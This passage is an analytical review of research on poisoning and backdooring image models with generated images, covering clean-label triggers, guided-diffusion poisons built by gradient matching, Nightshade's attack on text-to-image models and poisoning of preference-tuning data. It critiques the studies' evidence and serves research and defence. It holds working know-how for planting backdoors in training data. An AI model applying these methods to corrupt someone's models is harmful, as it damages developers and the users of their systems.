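The score shows no clear trend up to 33% synthetic, dipping at 17% and then recovering. The decline above 50% is clearer, but the results vary so much within each row that the smaller differences may be chance. Part of the decline may simply reflect a shortage of real scans. With 150 synthetic scans available, a set that is 83% synthetic has room for only about 30 real ones, unless the team used some scans more than once. The study didn't train networks on those few real scans alone, so its results can't separate the harm done by synthetic scans from the harm of losing real ones. Even at 83% synthetic, the networks classified 99.7% of pixels correctly on average, because a tumour fills so little of a scan that a network can miss much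 of it and still get nearly every pixel right.

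## Do existing backdoor attacks work as well on generated images as on photographs?

Existing attacks mostly do worse when the attacker has to put the trigger on generated images, according to what appears to be the only direct comparison. Xiang and colleagues tested six attacks designed for photographs, first on small sets of photographs and then on the same sets enlarged with generated images. Average success fell for five of the six. But four of the attacks hardly worked on photographs either, so nearly all the evidence comes from the other two. The cause of the drop is still unclear.

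### The comparison

The experiment used six datasets. Three are common backdoor benchmarks, cut down to 100 photographs per class: CIFAR-10, ImageNet-10 (ten ImageNet classes) and CelebA (celebrity faces in eight classes, based on makeup, smile and open mouth). The other three are Caltech-101 (102 classes of object, averaging 30 photographs per class), Cars (196 classes of car, averaging 42) and Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog, averaging 104).

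To enlarge a dataset, the team made four variants of every photograph with DistDiff, a method based on Stable Diffusion 1.4. DistDiff adds some noise to a compressed version of the photograph and then removes it, so a variant tends to keep the broad layout but differ in detail. The existing attacks added their triggers to the finished images, so the generator could not blur them away.

The poison rate was 20% of the target class in both conditions. With 100 photographs per class, 20 were poisoned. The enlarged set had 500 images per class, of which the attacker could alter only the 400 generated ones. The number of poisoned images in that set was 100 by the paper's definition of the poison rate, but about 80 by its pseudocode. The researchers then trained a standard classifier on each set and tested it on real images.

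Two of the six attacks are recent and rely on optimised triggers. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) searches for a single faint pattern that makes a classifier more confident in the target class. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues) trains a network to draw a different faint trigger for each image, while repeatedly retraining a stand-in for the victim's classifier. The other four attacks are older. A clean-label version of BadNets uses a small patch as the trigger. Label-Consistent distorts the images to make them hard to classify before adding the trigger. Refool disguises the trigger as a reflection. Sleeper Agent alters images so that they affect training much as mislabelled ones would.

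| Attack | Average success, photographs only | Average success, with generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 25.31% | 18.35% |
| COMBAT | 22.70% | 7.86% |
| Refool | 6.04% | 3.84% |
| BadNets | 5.96% | 7.21% |
| Sleeper Agent | 4.21% | 2.42% |
| Label-Consistent | 2.43% | 1.81% |

None of the bottom four attacks had a success rate above 13% on any dataset, so changes in their rates mean little. The rise for BadNets is an example. Its success rates on ImageNet-10, 11.4% and 11.2%, equal 57 and 56 images out of 500, whereas most of the other attacks' rates on that dataset fit a total of 450. The BadNets figures therefore seem to include 50 test images that belong to the target class. If so, BadNets would have a success rate of about 10% even if the classifier ignored the trigger.

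The results for the two stronger attacks vary a great deal between datasets.

| Dataset | Narcissus, photographs | Narcissus, with generated | COMBAT, photographs | COMBAT, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.93% | 6.40% | 10.77% | 8.77% |
| ImageNet-10 | 14.89% | 12.44% | 40.89% | 14.89% |
| CelebA | 73.20% | 75.20% | 44.77% | 17.31% |
| Caltech-101 | 19.53% | 0.26% | 0.31% | 0.89% |
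| Cars | 4.89% | 4.64% | 21.36% | 0.88% |
| Pets | 32.44% | 11.15% | 18.08% | 4.40% |

COMBAT was much less effective with generated images on all four datasets where it had worked with photographs. Narcissus also became less effective, almost entirely because of drops on Caltech-101 and Pets. On CelebA, where Narcissus worked best, it did slightly better with generated images, so generated images do not reliably protect even against an attack designed for photographs.

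Some of these differences may be due to chance. The paper reports one result per setting, with no margin of error, and always uses the same target class. Clean accuracy also varied erratically. With Refool on CelebA, the poisoned and clean classifiers differed by 10 points for photographs and by 12 points in the opposite direction for the enlarged set.

### Why the attacks were weak to begin with

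Both of the stronger attacks did far better in their original tests, which used full-size datasets. Huynh and colleagues reported success rates of 97.73% on CIFAR-10, 83.78% on ImageNet-10 and 99.84% on CelebA after poisoning 5% of each whole training set. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, half of the target class. Zeng and colleagues reported 97.36% for Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images among 50,000, whereas Xiang and colleagues got 6.93% from the same attack with 20 among 1,000.

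These tests differ in trigger strength as well as dataset size. Zeng and colleagues tripled the strength of the trigger on test images, while Xiang and colleagues started from a fainter trigger and doubled its strength. When Huynh and colleagues ran Narcissus on full CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images and without strengthening the trigger, it succeeded 47.86% of the time.

Xiang and colleagues also adjusted every attack to keep its trigger invisible, which can make an attack less successful. In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared seven existing clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. Success rates ranged from 70% to 98% when each attack used its own settings, and from 23% to 75% when all seven had the same limit on how much any pixel could change.

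Even the same attack on the same dataset can give very different results. Using clean-label BadNets on full CIFAR-10, Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2024) got 78.28% in *Wicked Oddities* by poisoning 20% of the target class, while Huynh and colleagues got 5.49% after poisoning 50%. Patch design may explain part of the difference, since Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* that black-and-white patterns work much better than single-colour patches.

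The low averages in the main comparison therefore reflect small datasets and faint triggers, and do not measure what these attacks could do to a large training set that contains generated images.

### The proposed explanation

Xiang and colleagues base their explanation on a theorem by Yu and colleagues that limits how often a clean-label backdoor can fail. In a clean-label attack, the network sees the trigger during training only on correctly labeled images of one class, such as airplanes. Nothing in the training set requires it to classify a dog with the same trigger as an airplane. The theorem gives three conditions under which the trigger can still cause this error.

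Let $f$ be the victim's network and $g$ a network trained on clean data, and let $P(x)$ be the trigger for image $x$.

- The clean network has little confidence that a triggered airplane is an airplane. The number $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on its average confidence.
- Triggers look alike whether they come from airplanes or from other classes. The number $\lambda$ equals 1 when the trigger is always identical and grows as the triggers diverge.
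- The difference between the two networks' outputs, $f-g$, is nearly the same for the trigger alone as for the trigger on an image. The number $\tau$ limits the discrepancy.

The victim's network has learned its training set, so it gives triggered airplanes a high probability of being airplanes, while the clean network gives them a low one. The difference $f-g$ is therefore large on these images, and by the third condition it is also large for the trigger alone. By the second condition, it is large for triggers made for dogs too. Applying the third condition again shows that the difference is large for dogs with the trigger added, so the victim's network classifies them as airplanes.

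In the form that Xiang and colleagues use, the bound is

$$\text{attack error} \le \lambda \cdot O\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\big(L + R\big) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N\alpha}} + \epsilon + \tau + \frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}\right)$$

The attack error measures how badly the network fails to give triggered images the target label. $\alpha$ is the poison rate within the target class, $L$ is the loss on the poisoned training set, and $N$ is the number of training images. $R$ measures how flexible the network is, which matters because a very flexible network can fit its training set without learning anything general. The bound may fail with a small probability, roughly $\delta$, and the $O$ hides constant factors.

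Xiang and colleagues set aside $L$ and $R$ and look for whatever else could differ between photographs and generated images. They argue that $\lambda$ and $\tau$ depend only on the trigger and that the square-root term depends only on the poison rate, the size of the dataset and $\delta$. This leaves $\epsilon$. They call its smallest possible value adversarial perturbation sensitivity, or APS:

$$\text{APS} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}^c}\big[g_c(x + P(x))\big]$$

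Here $\mathcal{D}^c$ is the distribution of target-class images and $g_c$ is the probability that the clean network gives to the target class. APS is a clean network's confidence in the right answer after someone adds the trigger. Despite the name, a high APS means that the trigger hardly disturbs the network. A higher APS raises the limit on the attack's error. The proposed explanation is that generated images have a higher APS than photographs.

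Confidence matters because a network learns little from a trigger on an image it already recognises. With the usual training loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class, the gradient on that class's score has magnitude $1-p$. This is 0.05 if the network is already 95% sure that a triggered picture shows an airplane, and 0.70, fourteen times as large, if it is only 30% sure.

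Experiments on photographs support this reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the target-class images in CIFAR-10 by how hard they were to learn and found that poisoning harder ones made an attack more successful. They then selected images that a pretrained network represented as unlike the rest of their class. This raised the success of BadNets from 45.01% to 91.68% with 10% of the class poisoned. Wu and colleagues selected images that a network kept misclassifying during a trial run, taking into account which wrong classes it predicted. At the same poison rate, success rose from 37.24% to 82.13%. Nguyen and colleagues also use this idea to explain why dirty-label attacks are strong, since a picture of a dog labelled "airplane" has almost no ordinary content that could justify the label.

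If generated images are unusually typical of their class, backdoor triggers should work less well on them. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on photographs recognise generated images comparatively well, which is consistent with the images being typical. However, their images were generated from text prompts, whereas DistDiff makes variants of particular photographs. A variant of an unusual photograph may inherit whatever makes the original hard to recognise.

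### How well the explanation fits

The paper reports APS for only two of the six datasets and does not identify the existing attack or attacks behind the figures.

| Dataset | Existing attacks on photographs | Existing attacks on generated images | Trigger introduced during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Pets | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

On ImageNet-10, APS is 0.12 higher for generated images than for photographs, as the explanation predicts. On Pets it is only 0.01 higher, yet COMBAT's success falls from 18.08% to 4.40%, a larger proportional loss than on ImageNet-10. The explanation fits Narcissus even less well, because that attack loses about two-thirds of its success on Pets and only about a sixth on ImageNet-10.

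A further problem is that an attack with a worse APS can succeed more often, as the last column shows for an attack that Xiang and colleagues designed. On ImageNet-10, its APS of 0.38 is worse for the attacker than the 0.33 of existing attacks on photographs. But it succeeded 72.44% of the time, compared with 40.89% for COMBAT, the best existing attack on photographs in that dataset.

Such results are consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper bound on the error. An attack with a bound of 90% could have an actual error of 30%, while another with a bound of 70% has an actual error of 60%. The bound may also be too loose to exclude any result, because it contains unspecified constants and nobody has calculated its value for these datasets.

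The theorem also probably doesn't apply here, because Yu and colleagues assume that the original training images are independent samples from the same distribution as the test images. Generated variants come from a different distribution, and four variants of one photograph are not independent. Among the remaining terms, $\epsilon$ and $\tau$ both depend on the images, since the definition of $\tau$ includes the network's response to the image with its trigger. COMBAT adapts its trigger to each image, so $\lambda$ can also change with the images in that attack.

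Yu and colleagues' own experiments show that a clean network's confidence on triggered images does not reliably predict which triggers will work better. They measured the clean network's loss on these images, which is high when the network has low confidence in the right answer. Noise designed separately for each image to mislead the network as much as possible produced a loss of 8.92, but the attack succeeded only 22% of the time. A trigger that combined such noise with a simple, repeated pattern produced a lower loss, 6.53, but succeeded 93% of the time. The image-specific noise strongly disturbs the clean network but gives the victim's network no consistent pattern to learn.

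The two strongest existing attacks, Narcissus and COMBAT, are a more serious difficulty because their designs raise APS. Narcissus looks for a pattern that increases confidence in the target class on images of that class. COMBAT includes a penalty that keeps a clean classifier correct on triggered images. Both should therefore have a high APS, yet both succeeded more than 97% of the time on full CIFAR-10.

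APS may still matter when the trigger stays the same and only the images change, as in the experiments with hard photographs. The same comparison would be right for generated images, but it needs separate results for each attack on all six datasets. It also needs a measurement without any trigger, to show whether the generated images were already easier to recognise.

### Other possible causes

Adding generated images changed several things at once. In the photograph-only condition, the poisoned training images and the test images came from the same source. In the enlarged condition, the trigger appeared only on generated images during training but on photographs during testing. The network could have learned the trigger partly in combination with the generator's textures, which photographs lack. Elsewhere in the paper, Xiang and colleagues give this kind of distribution shift as their reason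 for designing their own trigger on photographs. They did not test the classifiers on generated images with the trigger, which would have shown whether the classifiers had learned a backdoor that failed to carry over to photographs.

The enlarged training set was also five times as big. Since every classifier went through its training set 100 times, those in the enlarged condition had about five times as much training. They could have learned the target class's ordinary features better and so relied less on the trigger. But they were also trained on four or five times as many poisoned images, and the results on full CIFAR-10 show that a large training set does not by itself defeat Narcissus. A fair control would enlarge the set with more photographs, or at least train for the same number of steps.

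A bigger training set could explain the change in APS. If the clean network used for the generated images was trained on the enlarged set, it may have been a better classifier and therefore more confident. The paper does not specify which clean network it used for each figure.

Another possible weakness of COMBAT is that the attacker creates its trigger by imitating the victim's training, so the trigger suits the data used in the imitation. If the attacker uses photographs and the victim trains mostly on generated variants, the imitation is less accurate. This could explain why COMBAT lost more effectiveness than Narcissus, which in its original tests was robust to differences between the attacker's model and the victim's.

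No other group appears to have repeated the comparison. Lu and colleagues also attack classifiers trained on the output of diffusion models, but in their attack the generator itself carries the trigger. Wu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues poisoned only photographs. An experiment would separate most of these explanations if it put the same trigger on photographs in one run and on generated variants in another, with the enlarged training set otherwise unchanged.

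### Triggers introduced during generation

When Xiang and colleagues introduced the trigger during image generation, the attack's success rate averaged 71.74% across the six datasets. Generated training data are therefore not inherently resistant to backdoors. The rate was highest on CIFAR-10, at 98.27%, and lowest on Cars, at 39.91%, which the researchers attributed to that dataset's 196 classes. The attack also worked when the victim used a different kind of network from the one the attacker had prepared for, with success rates between 50% and 98% on the three datasets tested.

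These figures may overstate the effect of the poison, because a pattern that an attacker optimises to look like the target class can fool a classifier that never trained on poisoned data. When Huynh and colleagues removed the penalty from COMBAT, the resulting trigger succeeded 94.72% of the time on a poisoned classifier and 91.29% on an unpoisoned one. With the penalty, the figures were 97.73% and 6.60%. Xiang and colleagues report no test on an unpoisoned classifier, so it is unclear how much of their 71.74% depends on poisoned training data. This matters to developers because removing poisoned images does not stop a pattern that works without them.

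The same team tested whether people could spot the poisoned images. They told 20 participants what backdoor triggers typically look like and showed them groups of five images, each with one poisoned image and four clean ones. There were 200 groups for each of three datasets. Someone guessing at random would choose the wrong image 80% of the time. Participants chose the wrong image 80.78% of the time on CIFAR-10, 80.43% on ImageNet-10 and 79.45% on Cars.

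People who inspect a training set are therefore unlikely to find this trigger. But the test included no triggers on ordinary photographs, so it does not support the team's broader suggestion that the flaws in generated images help hide poison. The paper also does not specify whether the four clean images in each group were photographs or generated variants. If they were photographs, participants could not tell generated images from real ones either, and the trigger would have needed little further disguise.

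## Can poison generated from scratch be stronger than altered photographs?

Poison built on generated images has worked better than poison built on photographs, sometimes by a wide margin. The main evidence comes from *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, in which Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) steered a diffusion model towards images that suited their attack. They did not test the same generator without the steering, so the gain may have little to do with the images being synthetic. An earlier team that used a GAN got better results from altered photographs.

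### Blending two classes with a GAN

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) found that a clean-label backdoor works poorly when the network can recognise the poisoned images without the trigger. They added a small corner pattern to CIFAR-10 images of the target class and changed nothing else. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the class, or 1,250 images, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. They therefore looked for images that people would still label correctly but that would be hard for a network to learn.

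Their GAN turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. Similar lists give similar images, so a gradual move from one list to another changes one picture into another through plausible steps. The researchers searched for the list $z_1$ that best reproduced a photograph from the target class, such as a frog, and the list $z_2$ that best reproduced a photograph from another class, such as a horse. They then generated a blend:

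$$x = G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau\,z_2\big)$$

At $\tau = 0$ the result is an approximate copy of the frog, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the horse. (The paper's formula swaps the two weights, but its pictures fit this version.) The researchers added the trigger to the blend and kept the label "frog".

A larger $\tau$ made the attack more successful, because the network could learn less from the frog itself, but it also made the label less believable. Turner and colleagues stopped at $\tau = 0.2$, where every image they inspected still matched its label. They judged this themselves and ran no study with outside participants. Within that limit, the blends worked much better than the trigger alone and generally better than a version without a generator, which faintly overlaid one photograph on another.

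The team's other method started from real photographs and changed their pixels slightly to increase a separate classifier's error as much as possible. The total change could be at most the equivalent of shifting every colour value in the image by about 5 brightness levels out of 255. With 75 poisoned images, 1.5% of the target class, this attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. The trigger alone had no useful effect with fewer than 300 poisoned images.

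The altered photographs did better than the GAN blends, especially when the researchers allowed larger changes. Turner and colleagues suspect the blends did worse because they were blurry. Suppose a network adds up points for and against "frog". A blurry blend has few points either way, so the network can fit the "frog" label by learning to give the trigger one point. A photograph altered to mislead the network might have three points against "frog", so the network has to learn to give the trigger more than three. At test time the attacker puts the trigger on a sharp photograph of a horse, which also has about three points against "frog", so only the stronger trigger works.

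Two further experiments fit this account. In the first, the researchers added random noise to the poisoned images before adding the trigger. A little noise usually helped the attack, but a lot ruined it. In the second, they tracked the training loss on poisoned photographs. With the trigger present, the loss was as low as on clean images, or lower. When they removed the trigger, the loss stayed high throughout training, because the network had learned to label these pictures almost entirely by the trigger.

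Poor image quality can weaken a backdoor. A useful base image is hard for the network to classify but still full of clear detail, and the GANs of 2019 had trouble producing such images.

### Steering a diffusion model

Most attackers start from randomly chosen photographs, although some photographs make much more effective poison than others. Sleeper Agent, an earlier attack by some of the researchers behind the diffusion study, selects photographs that cause large changes in a network's weights during training. It can only choose from photographs already in the dataset, whereas a generator can produce new candidates and adjust them as it generates them.

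Souri and colleagues combined their generator with a technique called gradient matching. Suppose the attacker wants the victim's network to call one particular photograph of a dog a bird. Training on that photograph with the label "bird" would do it, but the false label would be easy to see. The attacker instead looks for pictures of birds that change the network's weights in nearly the same direction. If $g_p$ is the weight change from a poisoned bird and $g_a$ is the change from the mislabelled dog, the attacker tries to minimise

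$$\ell = 1 - \frac{\langle g_p, g_a \rangle}{\|g_p\|\,\|g_a\|}$$

The loss is 0 when the two changes point the same way and 1 when they are unrelated. For a backdoor, $g_a$ is computed from several dog images that contain the trigger and are labeled "bird". The poisoned bird images never show the trigger, so nobody can find it by searching the training set.

Guidance adds a correction each time the diffusion model removes noise. The program estimates what the finished image $\hat{x}_0$ will look like, calculates how the current noisy image $x_t$ affects a chosen loss, and adjusts the noise prediction:

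$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + s\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell(\hat{x}_0)$$

The number $s$ sets the strength of the correction. Souri and colleagues used two corrections together. One kept the image recognisable as a bird, and the other, which was much weaker, lowered the gradient-matching loss. If the second correction had been strong, it could have spoiled the picture or turned the bird into a dog. At the strength they used, the birds often took on the colours of the dog photograph but remained birds.

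The researchers then applied an existing attack to the generated images, making small pixel changes to lower the loss further. They produced many more poisoned images than they needed and kept those with the lowest loss.

### Success rates and the number of trials

The table compares this method with the strongest existing attacks on photographs, which were Witches' Brew for targeted attacks and Sleeper Agent for backdoors. Both use gradient matching, and the limit on pixel changes was the same for photographs and generated images.

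| Attack | Poisoned images | Success with photographs | Success with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0% | 30% |
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20% | 70% |
| Targeted, ImageNet | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Targeted, ImageNet | 100 | 20% | 80% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 13.44% | 35.28% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 29.11% | 47.71% |
| Backdoor, ImageNet | 100 | 3.50% | 14.00% |

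The poison is a very small share of the whole training set, at 0.1% (50 images) in CIFAR-10 and about 0.008% (100 images) in ImageNet. But all of it goes into one class, and 100 images are about 8% of an average ImageNet class. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images did not fall, and none of the seven defences tested stopped the attack completely.

Each targeted result is an average over ten randomly chosen pairs of a target image and a false class, so the rise from 20% to 70% means seven successes instead of two. If the two attacks were equally strong and each had its own ten random trials, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The figure is 21% for the gap between 0% and 30%, and 2% for the gap between 20% and 80%. The individual rates are therefore imprecise, but the direction is fairly secure because generated images did better in every comparison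 in the paper. The backdoor rates also average ten pairs, so they are less precise than their decimal places imply.

Ten targets may also be an unrepresentative sample. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching to attack 100 photographs of planes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. With 1% of the whole training set poisoned, the average success rate was 79%. About 59% of the attacks worked in all eight repeats, while 17% worked in fewer than 40% of the repeats.

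The choice of target matters more when the attacker has little poison. Xu and colleagues also attacked photographs of dogs by poisoning 0.1% of the training set, the same share as Souri's 50 images. They succeeded 26% of the time on dogs that an unpoisoned network had classified correctly throughout training, and 66% of the time on dogs that it had often got wrong. With ten targets, a few unusually easy or hard ones could shift the success rate considerably. The comparison would be fairer if both attacks used the same ten pairs, but the paper does not specify whether they did.

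### Could people recognise the generated images?

To check that the labels were believable, Souri and colleagues asked people to sort 500 generated base images and 500 CIFAR-10 photographs into the ten classes, without telling them which images were generated. Participants labelled 96.8% of the generated images correctly, compared with 93% of the photographs.

The generated images were thus at least as easy to recognise as the real ones, which is what a clean-label attack requires. The study did not directly measure how real the images looked. It also used the base images, before the final pixel changes, and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, too small to show many of the faults that people notice in larger images.

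Later work gives some evidence about how larger images look to people after their pixels are altered. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on the pairs of images that people rank when developers tune a text-to-image generator to human preferences. The attackers made their base images with two recent generators, Flux.1 and Z-Image-Turbo, and then changed each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. Three people judged each of 120 pairs and flagged 0.83% of the altered images as anomalous. In 91.67% of pairs, they preferred the altered image to an inferior one, which gave the attackers the ranking they wanted without controlling the judges.

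### Steering, selection or realism?

The diffusion study does not compare guided images with unguided ones in its main text or appendix. A simple test, in principle, would be to set the strength of the poisoning correction to zero, generate ordinary birds with the same model, and apply the same pixel changes and final selection. If these birds worked as well as the guided ones, the benefit would come from generated images in general or from the selection. The benefit would come from the guidance if the unguided birds worked no better than photographs.

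Nguyen and colleagues showed with hard-to-learn photographs from CIFAR-10 that selection alone can have a large effect, but the gain depends on the data. On a set of German traffic signs, with 5% of the target class poisoned, their best selection method raised the success rate of a BadNets trigger only from 5.72% to 10.37%.

Souri and colleagues kept only their best poisoned images, so some of their gain could come from this final selection. The backdoor comparison may be less affected because the original Sleeper Agent method also selects its photographs. If the researchers ran it that way, guided images beat photographs that were also chosen for the attack. However, Sleeper Agent selects promising photographs at the start, which is not the same as keeping the most effective poison at the end.

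Another experiment suggests that the base images themselves affect an attack's success. The researchers steered the generator with Sleeper Agent's loss, then used the images in a different backdoor attack, which matches features instead of weight changes. With 50 images, that attack's success rate rose from 1.54% to 17.58%. The generated images therefore helped an attack they were not designed for, although they had still been steered.

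Part of the gain may be specific to the attacker's own model, judging by the results on unfamiliar networks. In the main tests, the attacker knew the victim's architecture, ResNet-18. When the victim used ResNet-34, a close relative, generated images raised backdoor success from 15.74% to 39.64% with 50 poisoned images. With the less similar VGG11, success rose only from 11.20% to 12.62%. If generated images were better base images in general, the gain should depend less on the victim's network. This evidence is weak because attacks on photographs also transfer poorly and each result again comes from few trials.

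Realism and optimisation are also hard to separate because the CIFAR-10 generator was a diffusion model trained on the victim's own type of data. Its images probably matched the photographs more closely than those of a general text-to-image model would. Souri and colleagues list this as a limitation, and leave open whether an ordinary generator with suitable prompts would work. An attacker without access to most of the training set could not copy their method exactly. They presented the work at a 2024 workshop, and no later study appears to have run the missing comparison. Research on generated poison has continued. *CBV* (2026), for example, uses diffusion models to make clean-label poison for models that process both images and text, and assumes an attacker who publishes a dataset and knows nothing about the victim's model.

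### Why uniform images can make stronger poison

A generator's lack of variety, which makes its output poor training data, can be useful to an attacker. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) builds an attack on text-to-image models around this idea. It was meant to let artists and companies discourage developers from training on their work without permission. A model trained on enough Nightshade images produces the wrong thing for an ordinary word, such as a cat whenever the prompt mentions a dog.

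The attack is possible because the attacker has to outweigh only the images connected with one word, and even a huge training set contains relatively few of those. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images.

Shan and colleagues first tried plain mislabelling, such as pairing pictures of cats with captions about dogs. They trained a model from scratch on a million images, with an average of 2,260 related to each targeted word. With 500 mislabelled images, 77% of the model's pictures no longer showed the requested subject, as measured by a classifier. With 1,000, this rose to 92%. Against large pretrained models, the attack needed about 750 mislabelled images to succeed 85% of the time.

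To reduce these numbers, the team made the poison more consistent. Ordinary photographs of cats differ in breed, pose, background and caption, so each one changes the model's weights in a somewhat different direction and the changes partly cancel. A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose each image pushes the weights by an amount $m$ in the direction the attacker wants, plus a random push of typical size $\sigma$. After $n$ images the useful push is $nm$, while the random pushes add up to only about $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. The ratio between them is

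$$\frac{nm}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,m}{\sigma}$$

If the attacker halves $\sigma$ by using more uniform images, a quarter as many images give the same ratio.

The researchers obtained uniform images by prompting a generator with "a photo of a cat". The resulting images are close to the model's typical depiction of a cat, with little of the variation found in photographs. The researchers also used only captions that focused strongly on the word "dog".

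Nightshade's finished poison, however, consists of altered photographs. A generated cat with a caption about a dog would be easy to catch, so the attacker takes a real photograph of a dog and changes it slightly until its features resemble those of the generated cat. The caption still looks right to a person, even though the model is training on something close to a cat. The generated image is only a template and never enters the training set.

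With 50 of these images, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time on the four models tested, and with 200, more than 84% of the time. Plain mislabelling needed at least five times as many images for a similar effect. The attack needed more images as the amount of clean data grew, about 2% of the number of clean images related to the word. When attacker and victim used different models, the attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time with 200 images.

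The damage also spread to related words. In SDXL, 100 poisoned images aimed at one word caused failures in 76% of pictures for the words closest to it in meaning, such as "puppy" for "dog", but in 5% for distant words. Attacking 250 words at once, with 100 images each, made the whole model worse, raising its FID from 15.0 to 39.6. A model poisoned with 500 images still failed 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones.

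These results support the explanation but do not prove it, because Nightshade differs from plain mislabelling in its captions, templates and pixel changes, and the main experiments do not vary the templates alone. The pixel changes probably do not account for Nightshade's advantage by themselves. When Shan and colleagues adapted Glaze, an earlier tool that also shifts an image's features, the attack needed about 800 images, roughly as many as mislabelling.

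*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes a way to poison a generator that doesn't rely on low variety. The attack changes how often two features occur together while keeping the overall frequency of each. For example, half the faces in a set might wear glasses and half might smile, both before and after the attack, but afterwards most of the smiling faces wear glasses. The researchers induced and suppressed such links in two generative models without a visible loss of quality. A developer who checks the proportion of each feature separately would miss the change.

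### Why generated images hinder some attacks and help others

Xiang and colleagues found that existing attacks mostly lose strength on generated images, but Souri and colleagues found the opposite. The images in the two studies had different purposes. Xiang's were variants intended as good examples of their class, so the network may have learned to classify them without relying much on the trigger that the attacker added afterwards.

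Souri's attacker generated the images for the attack and put no trigger on them. A clear, recognisable bird doesn't weaken such an attack as long as training on it changes the weights in the direction the attacker wants. This may be why the generated images could be easier for people to label than photographs and still make stronger poison.

The same distinction explains why typical images help Nightshade but should hinder an ordinary clean-label backdoor. Nightshade's attacker wants the model to learn what the generated cat looks like, which it does faster when the cat is more typical. Turner and colleagues used their GAN to make images less typical because a backdoor attacker wants the network to learn the trigger instead.

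Who controls the generator therefore seems to matter more than whether the images are synthetic. When developers generate their own images with a trustworthy model, an attacker cannot choose the base images but could still alter them later. Developers who collect images from the web lose that protection, and even a sharp, realistic and correctly labelled image may have been designed by an attacker.

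## Does a poisoned image have to be consistent as a whole?

A model can probably learn from a poisoned image whose parts don't fit together. Researchers have planted backdoors by pasting or editing objects into training images, and photographs of the real objects then activated the backdoors. Consistency matters more to people inspecting a dataset than to models, because people easily notice a badly pasted logo. The evidence about models is indirect because the experiments changed more than the images' structure.

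### What classifiers take from an image

For several years, many researchers believed that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture. A 2019 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues popularised the idea. It used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of clocks. The networks tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape.

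*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes this interpretation. The "texture" in those pictures still contained pieces of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

In their own test, Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroyed the overall layout. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up the parts of the object. In another version, a filter smoothed away much of the texture but kept the main edges. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained. A vision transformer is a network that divides an image into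 patches and uses attention to combine them.

| Viewer | Shuffled, 9 pieces | Shuffled, 36 pieces | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The networks relied most on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and much less on how the parts were arranged. Better training reduced this reliance in ResNet-50 about as much as switching to an ordinary transformer did. The test may understate the role of texture, because the filter removed only about half of it by the researchers' measure. They also mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 already classified with high confidence.

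A shuffled photograph of a dog still contains an ear or a paw that gives the answer away. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed this clue by generating sets of 16 square patches that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another. For example, the same patches might make a wolf or an elephant. A network scores a point only if it names both pictures $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ correctly:

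$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\big]$$

With nine categories, random guessing would score about 1%. BagNets, which look only at small patches, scored between 1% and 6%, and ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A vision transformer trained on ordinary class labels did little better, at 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same type trained to match images with text, scored 77.8%, although the two transformers have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. The training method made a much larger difference than the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer. The published scores are all consistent with a test of 72 pairs, so gaps of a few points mean little.

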